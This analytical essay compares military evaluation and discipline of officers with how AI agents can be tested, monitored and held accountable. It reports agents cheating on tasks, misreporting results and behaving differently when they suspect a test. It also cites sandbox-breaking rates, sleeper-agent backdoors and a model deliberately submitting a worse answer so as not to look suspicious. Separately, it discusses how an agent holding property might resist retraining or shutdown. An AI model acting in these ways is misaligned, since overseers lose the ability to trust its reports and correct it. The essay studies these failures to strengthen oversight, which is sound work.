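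The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%.

No officer can produce a record like that. If a captain has made 30 difficult decisions, all of them well, the upper bound on the captain's failure rate is still about 10%. The Army promotes the captain anyway because it also knows how thousands of earlier officers with similar schooling and records turned out. For a new AI model, the nearest equivalent to those officers is a handful of earlier versions.

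A tester can also rerun a situation with one detail changed, or give a rejected model the same tasks as the chosen one, which the Army can't do with rejected colonels. In a simulation, an agent can delete a company's backups a thousand times without real damage, whereas an army won't destroy one of its own depots to test an officer.

The bound of 3/*n* assumes, among other things, that somebody notices every failure. If graders catch only 60% of failures, the bound after 3,000 apparently clean trials rises from 0.1% to 0.17%. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher describes nearly missing a failure by Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models. Automated graders had marked some runs as cheating, but the model's own account was so convincing that the graders seemed to be at fault. In fact, the model had misreported the numbers in its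 code.

### A thousand runs of the same situation

The bound also assumes that trials are independent, which they aren't if most of them repeat a few situations. Suppose a tester writes 30 situations and runs each 100 times. An agent that handles a situation well once will probably do so again, so the hundredth run adds much less information than the first. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per situation and *ρ* measures how alike the results of those runs are, from 0 to 1. With *ρ* at 0.5, the 3,000 trials count as only about 59 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 5%.

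Failures can cluster in a few environments. On a benchmark that peralice was helping to build, Fable 5.2 cheated in close to 0% of runs in almost every environment, but it cheated often enough in two others to bring the average to about 10%. A tester who happened to leave those two out could have collected thousands of runs with almost no cheating.

The same problem affects the most useful public comparison of agents. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, which closely resembles the case of the agent with the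 cloud bill, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

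This is better evidence for choosing between agents than most selection boards get for choosing between officers. Every agent faced the same tasks, an outside company graded the results, and Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that developers can't train on them. The differences are also far too large to be noise, and a firm would learn a good deal just from seeing which agents scored worst.

The scores are less useful for predicting how often an agent will cheat at a particular firm. An average of 0.8% could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats very rarely in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a firm whose work resembles that one scenario could see far more cheating than the average suggests. Rankings also depend on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's results, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times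 as often as Fable 5.2 on peralice's benchmark.

It is less clear what cheating on small tasks predicts about large ones. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) states one common view in its title, and armies reason similarly when they refuse to give command of a company to a lieutenant who falsified maintenance records. Cheating on small tasks is stronger evidence about conduct on large ones than honesty on small tasks is. A lieutenant with honest maintenance records may never have had a strong reason to lie, and an agent that completes easy tasks honestly may not have needed to cheat.

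### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In a purely hypothetical case, a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, but only the 4% in which it didn't consider that it might be in a test show how it behaves at work. That leaves 120 trials, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%.

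This is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider that it is in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that comes closer to the problem. Anthropic's reviewers examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and, in 43% of the transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5. Excluding 43% of the trials instead of 96% gives a much milder result:

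| Which of the 3,000 clean trials count | Number | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Those in which awareness of a test did not shape a choice (57%) | 1,710 | 0.18% |
| Those in which the model did not consider a test (4%) | 120 | 2.5% |

The last row also assumes that the model never suspects a test while doing real work. If it suspected one half the time, its clean behaviour when it suspects a test would apply to that half of its work, and the bound would fall to 1.25%. These percentages come from different sets of tests, so the table shows only how much the results depend on the effect of the model's awareness of being tested. As cheema complains, Anthropic's system card for the model gives neither the size nor the direction of that effect.

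Other research suggests the opposite, that tests make agents look safer than they are. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. When peralice added a line telling Fable 5.2 that its environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These results come from a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls them tentative.

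OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar real use on long tasks where agents ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for changed its performance substantially, whereas telling it that it was being tested made no significant difference. A false description of the purpose pushed performance the other way. The gap between tests and real use was widest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

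Their explanation also fits the results that seem to contradict it. The line that peralice added revealed not only that there was a test but that it was about behaviour. In its hacking exercise, Mythos 5 knew that the test was about hacking, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that it often reasoned that the real people it was attacking were simulated. An agent that thinks it is showing its skill may take risks that it would avoid if it thought somebody was checking its restraint. Soldiers take similar risks on exercises when they drive across a minefield that exists only on the umpire's map.

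Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation, because the model may reason the same way about the real world. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, particularly when the model could tell what the tester was looking for.

Forkast reports that Apollo Research found voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% in a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may just write down its suspicions less often, and counting mentions of tests can't show which.

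Officers also know they are being evaluated, and a captain behaves all year with the coming report in mind. But the report covers the captain's ordinary work, so there is no separate, unexamined job in which to behave differently. Most of what the report misses is conduct that superiors don't see, and the Army eventually asked subordinates about that.

### Uneven skills

People who can do a hard task in their trade can usually do the easy ones. This lets an army check some of an officer's abilities instead of all of them. A major who has planned a river crossing under fire can surely read a fuel report, so the army doesn't test that skill.

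An agent's record doesn't support such inferences nearly as well. Nichols treats task results from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) as a qualification record, but they show that Claude Mythos Preview failed a ten-second task although it could solve a thirty-hour one. The same model wrote software exploits that would take a well-paid expert a working day, yet failed a code-breaking challenge that no model in the suite has solved.

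Small numbers of attempts add to the problem. After six successes in six attempts at the thirty-hour task, the failure rate could still be as high as 39%, using the exact form of the bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/6). After two failures in two attempts at the ten-second task, the success rate could still be as high as 78%. METR's tasks are good for tracking how fast models improve, but a commander who wants to rely on an agent for one particular job needs many more attempts at that job.

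Nichols's answer is to certify each agent task by task, which is sound but laborious. If an agent does 40 kinds of work for a firm, 300 trials of each makes 12,000 trials. Running them may be cheap, but somebody has to write realistic situations for all 40 kinds and decide what counts as a failure. The agent will also eventually meet a kind of work that its certificate doesn't cover. An officer's general record would be at least some guide to how the officer would handle unfamiliar work.

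### When a new version arrives

An officer promoted to a new job is still the same person, but developers often replace the model behind an AI agent while the agent's job stays the same. The old model's record then applies only partly to the new one.

Anthropic's sandbox tests show how much can change. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, and Anthropic deliberately weakened this one. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), the models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in these shares of scenarios:

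| Model | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Using Mythos 5's record to predict Mythos 5.2's rate would have overestimated it more than twelvefold. Opus 5.5's record would have given an almost exact prediction, but nobody could have known in advance which of the two to use. The rate improved, although part of the change could be because Mythos 5.2 more often suspected that it was being tested. A future version's rate could worsen by just as much.

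In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used OpenAI's data on real use to track 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, from forbidden sexual content to deceiving users about the use of tools. Between GPT-5.2 and the next release, GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the other nine changed less. A predecessor's record is therefore useful, but the chance that it will still hold for a given kind of misbehaviour is only about even.

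Developers themselves rely on the records of earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with those models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. It also lists as limitations that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale and that models may be aware of tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Nichols wants technical officers to recertify a model whenever a commander retrains it, which follows aviation practice and makes sense. He also wants units to control their own models, mainly so that nobody can cut off their access. Control would let a unit leave its model unchanged, which matters at least as much here because the model's record could then keep growing, as an officer's does. The drawback is that the unit would fall behind as everyone else's models improve.

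### Learning from real use

Careers show how officers act under conditions that tests have trouble reproducing. A company commander has had to report a real accident, knowing that the report might hurt, and has made decisions on the fourth night without sleep, when a mistake could do real damage to real soldiers. An agent can also build up a record of real work through staged deployment, which is close to how lieutenants start. Its principal gives it little authority at first, logs everything it does, and extends its authority as the record grows.

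Logs of past use can even help predict how a new version will behave before its release. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted the misbehaviour. After the model's release, they ran the same count on its real conversations to check the forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

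This method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed by at least half. An older set of tests, which used prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Models suspected they were being tested about as rarely as they did in real use, presumably because nearly everything they saw was real.

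However, the method badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training reward. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think engineers can fix. Averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the method did no better than guessing that nothing would change. It also mostly covers chat. The main results leave out OpenAI's coding agent and its business customers, and they are based on judging one reply at a time, while an agent's worst decision may come after forty steps that changed the files it is working on.

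A firm could borrow the idea on a small scale. The payroll company could keep the orders it gave its agent over the past year, along with copies of its systems from those days, and give them to each new version before letting it touch anything. For the live work, it might use stages like these, with invented numbers:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What people do | Clean changes before the next stage | Upper bound |
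|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose changes | Carry them out | 100 | 3% |
| 2 | Make reversible changes after approval | Approve each one | 300 | 1% |
| 3 | Make reversible changes alone | Review the log every week | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 4 | Delete data after approval | Approve each deletion and keep a copy for 90 days | None: this is the last stage | None |

At 60 changes a week, the agent would need 23 weeks to reach the last stage. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with two newer versions in less time than that. The firm could start again with each version, but then its agent would never get past the third stage. Or it could let a new version skip some stages if it did as well as its predecessor on last year's orders. The second option is more practical, and resembles how an army treats an experienced officer who transfers from another service.

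The bounds in the table cover only the kind of change the agent makes in that stage. A thousand well-chosen server sizes are little evidence of how the agent would handle deletions, so stage 4 keeps a person involved. High stakes are also rare in ordinary work. In 23 weeks, the agent would see about five month-ends, when the payroll runs and a mistake would do the most harm. Five month-ends without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. Many officers have the same gap in their records, since they can reach battalion command without having fought a war.

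Approval can also distort the record. If a colleague catches the agent's mistakes in stage 2, the log may show no failures even though the agent would have failed alone. The firm should therefore count every rejected proposal as a failure. It should also plant a few bad proposals to test whether the colleague notices them.

People can search an AI agent's logs again when they learn what to look for, but the Army can't reread every conversation a colonel had as a captain. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later found a set of transcripts the scan had missed, which included a fourth case from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass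 flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. But the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, so a firm that gives its agent more authority because its logs look clean is also relying on whoever searched them.

Some failures don't show up in the log until it is too late. Nichols mentions experiments in which Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour that survived safety training. One wrote sound code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. A year of logged work in 2023 would have given that model an excellent record. The researchers built in the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by accident. The payroll firm could face a more ordinary version of this problem, because its agent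 has never worked close to a deadline with the safe savings used up. Practice runs can cover that case, but until the firm has also seen a few real ones, somebody who knows the payroll should approve what the agent does at the end of the month.

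## What can take the place of punishment and career consequences?

If an employee approves a change that stops the payroll, the firm can reprimand, demote or dismiss them, and they know this when they decide. The AI agent that proposed the change has no job to lose. Mission command gives officers wide latitude partly because they have to answer for how they use it, and an army can punish an officer far more severely than a firm can punish an employee.

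### How the US military punishes

The mildest formal sanction for an officer is a written reprimand. A superior can keep it in a local file or put it in the officer's permanent record, where promotion boards will read it. Since the services generally discharge captains and majors whom boards pass over twice, a reprimand in the permanent record can end a career several years later.

For minor offences, a commander can impose nonjudicial punishment, such as extra duty or loss of pay, without a trial. Serious offences go to a court-martial, a military criminal trial that can send people to prison. *U.S. military justice by the numbers* (2025) gives these totals for the 2024 fiscal year:

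| Service | Strength | Nonjudicial punishments | Per 1,000 people | Courts-martial | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 449,746 | 17,993 | 40 | 641 | 1.4 |
| Marine Corps | 172,300 | 5,066 | 29 | 229 | 1.3 |
| Air Force | 320,947 | 3,909 | 12 | 331 | 1.0 |

The Army used nonjudicial punishment more than three times as often as the Air Force, either because soldiers misbehaved more or because their commanders were stricter.

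Courts-martial mostly deal with ordinary crimes. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Report on the State of Military Justice for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), courts tried 314 cases and convicted in 261. Only 21 of the accused were officers. Prosecutors brought 190 charges for drug offences, 167 for sexual assault and 155 for domestic violence, but only 15 for wilfully disobeying a superior officer and none for misbehaviour before the enemy.

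An officer who shows poor judgement is more likely to lose command than to go to prison. *Navy Fires Admiral Who Ran Office Overseeing Unmanned Systems, Small Ships* (2025) counts 14 commanding officers whom the Navy publicly relieved in 2024, out of roughly 1,600. The usual reason given, "loss of confidence", can mean anything from weak results to drunk driving. The Navy doesn't wait for proof of fault. In February 2026 it relieved the captain of the destroyer *Truxtun* 11 days after a collision whose cause was still under investigation (U.S. Navy, 2026). Relieved officers don't always leave the service. *Navy Commodore Relieved of Duties, First In Role To Lose Job in 2026* (2026) describes a regimental commander who moved to a staff post.

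### What the sanctions do

Each sanction can do several jobs, and some of them are easier to replace than others:

| Job | How it works with an officer | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring | The officer foresees a penalty and avoids the offence | None, unless the agent cares about the consequences |
| Removing | Relief takes the officer out of command | Revoking the agent's access |
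| Correcting | A reprimand tells the officer what to change | New instructions or retraining |
| Warning others | Colleagues hear about the case | Incident reports for developers and users |
| Expressing blame | A conviction publicly condemns the act | Condemning the people behind the agent |

The military itself sometimes does one of these jobs without the others, as when it removes a commander in secret, which does little to warn other captains. *Navy relieves commander of destroyer USS Michael Murphy* (Roza and Slayton, 2026) reports that the Navy removed the ship's captain in September 2026 without announcing it, and the news came out only in November. The Navy had also quietly removed the leaders of a submarine that, according to two members of Congress, had struck the seabed.

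### When a penalty deters

Let *g* be what a subordinate gains from misconduct, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. A subordinate who weighs only these will comply when

*g* < *p* × *F*.

A penalty of 100 deters someone from pursuing a gain of 10 only if the chance of detection is above 10%. If the penalty is zero, even certain detection does not deter anyone.

A company commander who prefers good cover to the position his superior wants gains by digging in where he likes, even though no money is involved. The further his preferences are from his superior's, the more deterrence it takes to control him. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, built a theory of civil-military relations on this idea in *Armed Servants* (2003), with civilian leaders as the principals and the military as their agent. Feaver says the military "works" when it does what civilians want and "shirks"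 when it follows its own preferences, even if it works hard at them. Civilians decide how closely to monitor the military, which takes effort, and the military weighs the gain from shirking against the punishment it expects.

Feaver uses the model to explain why American officers resisted civilian wishes more often after the Cold War. He argues that their preferences had diverged from those of civilian leaders, and that they expected little punishment from President Clinton, whose standing with the military was weak. One punishment in the model is closer monitoring, which officers dislike because they value their autonomy. A firm can also monitor an AI agent more closely, which protects the firm but punishes the agent only if the agent values autonomy too.

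Critics object that Feaver says too little about professional duty, and mission command strongly supports their objection. When a unit is out of contact, *p* can be very small. If it is 1%, deterring a gain of 10 requires a penalty of more than 1,000. An army that depended on punishment alone could hardly let anyone work unobserved. Officers who behave well when out of contact must mostly have other reasons, such as conscience, habit or loyalty to the people beside them. An AI agent that can't be deterred therefore lacks one of the things mission command relies on, but probably not the main one.

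Penalties can also make subordinates less honest. Suppose superiors have a 10% chance of discovering an officer's mistake, and the penalty for hiding it is 100 if they do. The average penalty for hiding it is then 10, so an officer who thinks only of penalties will report the mistake if the penalty for reporting it is less than 10. Fewer officers would admit to honest mistakes if those mistakes ended careers, which is one reason for the U.S. Army's rule that commanders should underwrite good-faith mistakes in training.

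A threat to someone's career can deter them from doing their duty. The US Navy's military justice report for 2025 describes a meeting at which a colonel who oversaw the assignment of Marine Corps lawyers told defence lawyers that successfully defending their clients could harm their own assignments and promotions. An appeals court later dismissed the cases against two Marines whose lawyers had attended. An AI agent doesn't have a promotion to protect, so a superior can't pressure it this way.

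### Stopping and correcting an agent

Nichols points out that a commander can retrain, relieve or punish a person who fails. The commander can pull a failed agent from its mission, but the agent has no career to end and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols concludes that the part of the burden the agent cannot bear falls on the commander who fielded it.

Removing an agent limits the damage it can do, even if the threat of removal doesn't deter it. Suppose an agent keeps cutting corners, and its firm has a probability *p* of detecting each offence. If the firm revokes the agent's access as soon as it detects one, the agent commits 1/*p* offences on average, including the one detected. This average is ten when *p* is 10% and two when *p* is 50%. Better logs raise *p*, so they reduce the number of offences even if the agent is indifferent to being logged. They don't help if the first offence is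 deleting the only backup, which the firm has to block in advance.

Removing an agent is much easier than removing an officer. When the Navy removes a captain, it loses an experienced officer and has to find another, perhaps in the middle of a deployment. A firm can suspend an agent on a slight suspicion and restore its access an hour later without being unfair to anyone. It can tolerate many false alarms, as long as somebody can take over the work. But if it gives the work to another copy of the same model, the problem may remain.

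The firm also has to know who can withdraw an agent's authority and who can shut the agent down. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an agent's mandate, which is its authority to act for a principal, from its operation. A customer may hold the mandate while a vendor runs the agent. If the customer withdraws the mandate, the agent is no longer entitled to act, but it may still be running with working credentials. Ferreira therefore wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can actually shut it down. The paper is purely theoretical, but the distinction is a practical reason why the payroll company should revoke the agent's credentials itself and not rely on a message telling the agent to stop.

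Correction is harder when a firm rents its model, because the firm usually can't retrain it. The firm can change the agent's instructions, tools and access, but the experiments with Mythos 5 showed that a plain prohibition can greatly reduce harmful behaviour without eliminating it. Unlike an officer, who remembers a reprimand in the next job, an agent may keep a correction only if somebody adds it to the standing instructions.

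### Training is not quite punishment

Developers reward and penalise models mostly before anyone uses them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader, often a program or another model, scores the results. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The arithmetic resembles that of deterrence. Suppose cheating adds 10 points to a model's score, and the grader subtracts 100 when it detects the cheating. If *p* is the probability of detection, cheating changes the score by 10 − 100*p* on average. At a 5% detection rate, the model gains 5 points on average, so training makes cheating more likely. At 15%, it loses 5 on average, so training makes cheating less likely.

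But an officer considers a penalty that may still come, while training shapes how a model is disposed to act later, even if no penalty is coming. This could be better than deterrence, because a model that had learned not to cheat would behave well even when out of contact, much like an officer with a conscience.

A model that avoids cheating and a model that avoids cheating only where a grader would penalise it can get identical scores, so scores don't show which disposition a model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell the two models apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

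The researchers used versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents was meant to show an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

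Setting the grader against the leadership mattered. A model told only that the grader likes something might infer that its developers like it too, and do it to please them. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. This is how often the copies broke it:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
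|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

More training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, averaged over 14 tests. They also checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

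These were unfinished versions of an older model, tested on a narrow range of mostly coding tasks, so the rates are weak evidence about products in use. The documents may also have had effects of their own, since both sets made the earlier version break fewer promises than before, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. The gap between 87% and 9% is still too large to be noise, with about 300 runs behind each figure.

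The later version of o3 resembles the soldier in Feaver's model because its conduct depends on the consequences it expects. The 9% could count as a success for deterrence, since the model mostly keeps its word when it is convinced that graders reward honesty, but it may do so only while it believes that. An agent of this kind is the easiest to deter, but it is among the worst to send out of contact because nobody is grading it there.

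Penalising such a model more often may not solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues warn that training could change only its beliefs about what graders reward in particular settings, not its underlying preferences. The model might also learn to hide misconduct as a frightened officer would, even though it has no career to protect. They cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

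A developer's best equivalent of the Army's surveys of subordinates is to test whether a model behaves the same when it has reason to believe nobody will score it. Training on reasons and principles, as in Anthropic's work with its constitution, may also produce dispositions that depend less on the grader, though the evidence on how far they generalize is mixed.

### Who answers for the agent

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a problem he called the responsibility gap. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them could have foreseen and controlled what it did. But a machine that learns may do things that neither could have predicted. It then seems unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine.

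Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied the problem to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes. The weapon chose the target, not the commander who sent it, but nobody can punish the weapon because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for each wrongful death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

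Military doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but never responsibility, even for things no one foresaw. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) similarly argues that the principles of mission command keep the commander as the ultimate decision-maker. It also notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clearly defining them.

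The reply works well for relief from command, which doctrine allows without a finding that the commander had a guilty mind. The Navy relieved the captain of the *Truxtun* before anyone had established why the ship collided, and it could do the same to a commander whose drone hit the wrong target.

Holding the commander responsible works less well for criminal guilt. Under international law, commanders are guilty of their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If an agent can't have a guilty mind, it probably can't commit a crime, and it certainly can't be punished for one. A prosecutor would probably have to show that the commander's own conduct was criminal, for instance because the commander sent out a weapon knowing that it couldn't recognise surrender.

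A wrongful death that nobody intended or was reckless about falls between these cases. Armies already face such deaths when a missile malfunctions or a tired soldier makes an honest mistake. Most people accept that some terrible accidents deserve no punishment, so Sparrow's objection is weaker than it first appears. It becomes stronger as agents take over more decisions, because deaths for which an army would once have tried a soldier may become accidents with no one to try.

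The reply also makes the commander's position harder. When a lieutenant commits a crime, a court can convict the lieutenant while the army relieves the colonel of command. With an agent, any blame falls on people further up. In The Forge, McCallum suspected that people who are personally liable for an outcome might prefer to rely on other people, with whom they share the consequences, rather than on a machine.

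Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries that the blame will land on the wrong person. She describes a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had reportedly been watching a television show on her phone, so she wasn't blameless. But her job required her to watch a system for hours while rarely needing to intervene, and people are bad at staying attentive in those conditions.

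The colleague who approves an agent's changes at the payroll company could easily end up in the same position. In Anthropic's study, testers let through most of the planted dangerous commands, so missing one is normal and weak evidence of negligence. It would be fairer to hold responsible the manager who decided that the agent could delete data and that one tired person's approval was enough protection. That manager had the authority to choose differently and time to think.

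### Giving an AI agent something to lose

Another option is to give AI systems something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving some future AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They have in mind capable systems whose goals conflict with human goals. Under current law, people can switch off or retrain such a system at will, so it may have little to lose by attacking first, and people have reason to strike first too. Both sides could do better through trade. If an AI system could earn and keep property, it would have a peaceful way to pursue its goals, and it would lose future income if it turned on its trading partners.

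The threat of losing income might deter a system from misconduct if the loss, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds what the misconduct would gain. Suppose a system earns 1 a month from trade and expects to continue for 50 months. Losing its income is a penalty of about 50, so a chance of detection above 20% deters misconduct that would gain it 10. If its developer is going to replace it in five months, the penalty is at most 5, and even certain detection isn't enough. Because developers replace models every few months, a system would need to care about what happens to its successors or have a guarantee that it will last longer.

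Fines would also deter an agent only if it had stable goals that money can serve, and nobody has shown that today's office agents have these. An agent that cuts corners to finish a task may do so because of a habit from training, which a fine would not change. To use fines on these agents, someone would first have to give them a desire that money can serve, and then threaten to frustrate it.

Letting an agent hold savings could backfire, because it would then have a reason to resist anything that might make it lose them, including retraining, shutdown or honestly reporting its own mistake. Developers currently try to train models to accept all three. Salib and Goldstein can answer that a powerful system with conflicting goals would resist anyway, and that trade at least gives it a reason to stay peaceful. Their proposal makes more sense for systems that people can no longer reliably control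 than for an agent whose access a firm can revoke in a minute.

### Making the deployer pay

When a firm controls an agent, it is simpler to penalize the firm. Firms already respond to losses, and the people who run them have careers and savings. Suppose the payroll agent has a 2% chance each year of destroying records that would cost $100,000 to replace, and a lock on the records would cost $500. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, so the firm should buy the lock. But if the records belong to its clients and it never has to compensate them, the firm saves $500 by leaving the lock out. Making the firm liable for the loss gives it a reason to prevent it.

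Courts and legislators have started to close off the excuse that the AI did it:

- In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.
- A California law that took effect in January 2026 prevents those who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether it caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it.
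- The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People whom a defective product injures can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

These rules leave gaps. The European directive covers injury, damage to property and some loss of personal data, but it would not help workers who are paid late. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. In the United States, claims still depend mostly on state law and on general rules about negligence, products and contracts.

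A gap in liability law could encourage firms to delegate too much to AI agents. Employers generally have to pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Courts have usually treated software as a tool, so a person harmed by an AI agent may have to prove that the firm was negligent or the product defective. A firm could therefore reduce its liability for the same mistake by replacing a clerk with an agent. Holding firms liable for an agent's mistakes as they are for an employee's would remove that advantage without giving the agent any legal standing.

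The deployer also isn't always best placed to prevent the harm. The payroll company controls what its agent can reach, but the developer controls how the model was trained and tested. If the deployer pays for everything, the developer has less reason to fix a disposition that causes losses at thousands of firms, while a deployer that pays nothing can be careless about giving the agent passwords. Splitting liability according to what each could have prevented gives both a reason to act, though it lengthens lawsuits. A small firm may also be unable to pay for a large disaster, which is an argument for compulsory insurance.

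Liability puts much less pressure on an army. The law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims arising from wartime combat or in foreign countries. American soldiers generally can't sue the government over injuries from their service, and contractors have a defence if they built equipment to specifications the government approved and warned the government of the dangers they knew about. A civilian wrongly injured abroad by an American military AI agent would have little chance of making anyone pay.

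In war, then, the pressure to field a safe agent has to come mainly from inside the chain of command. The technical officers who certify models under Nichols's plan should have their careers at stake along with the commander's, because they will have seen the test results and had the authority to reject the model.

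## Does it matter that an AI agent does not share the fate of the mission?

The company commander at Corve can be killed by his own mistake, whereas an officer who certifies a bad model risks losing a career. If the commander misreads the ground and enemy armour crosses the ford, it will reach his company before anyone at battalion hears of the mistake. Unlike punishment, this danger does not depend on a superior finding out and deciding to act.

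Soldiers who will suffer if a plan fails have their own reasons to do things that nobody can supervise. The company commander will look for flaws in the order before he marches. He will report an open ford even if he should have noticed it earlier, because he wants help. His men will keep watch on a night when no one inspects them. An AI agent has no such reasons, because it is no worse off if it switches off the payroll servers and thousands of people go unpaid.

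### Why danger alone is not enough

A rifleman who shares the danger may still prefer to let others face it. Suppose 100 men hold a road, and each has a 50% chance of dying if the enemy breaks through. If one man stays at his post instead of hiding in a ditch, he lowers the chance of a breakthrough by one percentage point. That cuts his own risk of death by half a point, but staying at his post adds five points. A selfish man therefore hides, and if all 100 are selfish, the enemy gets through.

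Now suppose he cares about each of his 99 comrades a tenth as much as he cares about himself. Measured in points of his own survival, the benefit of staying becomes

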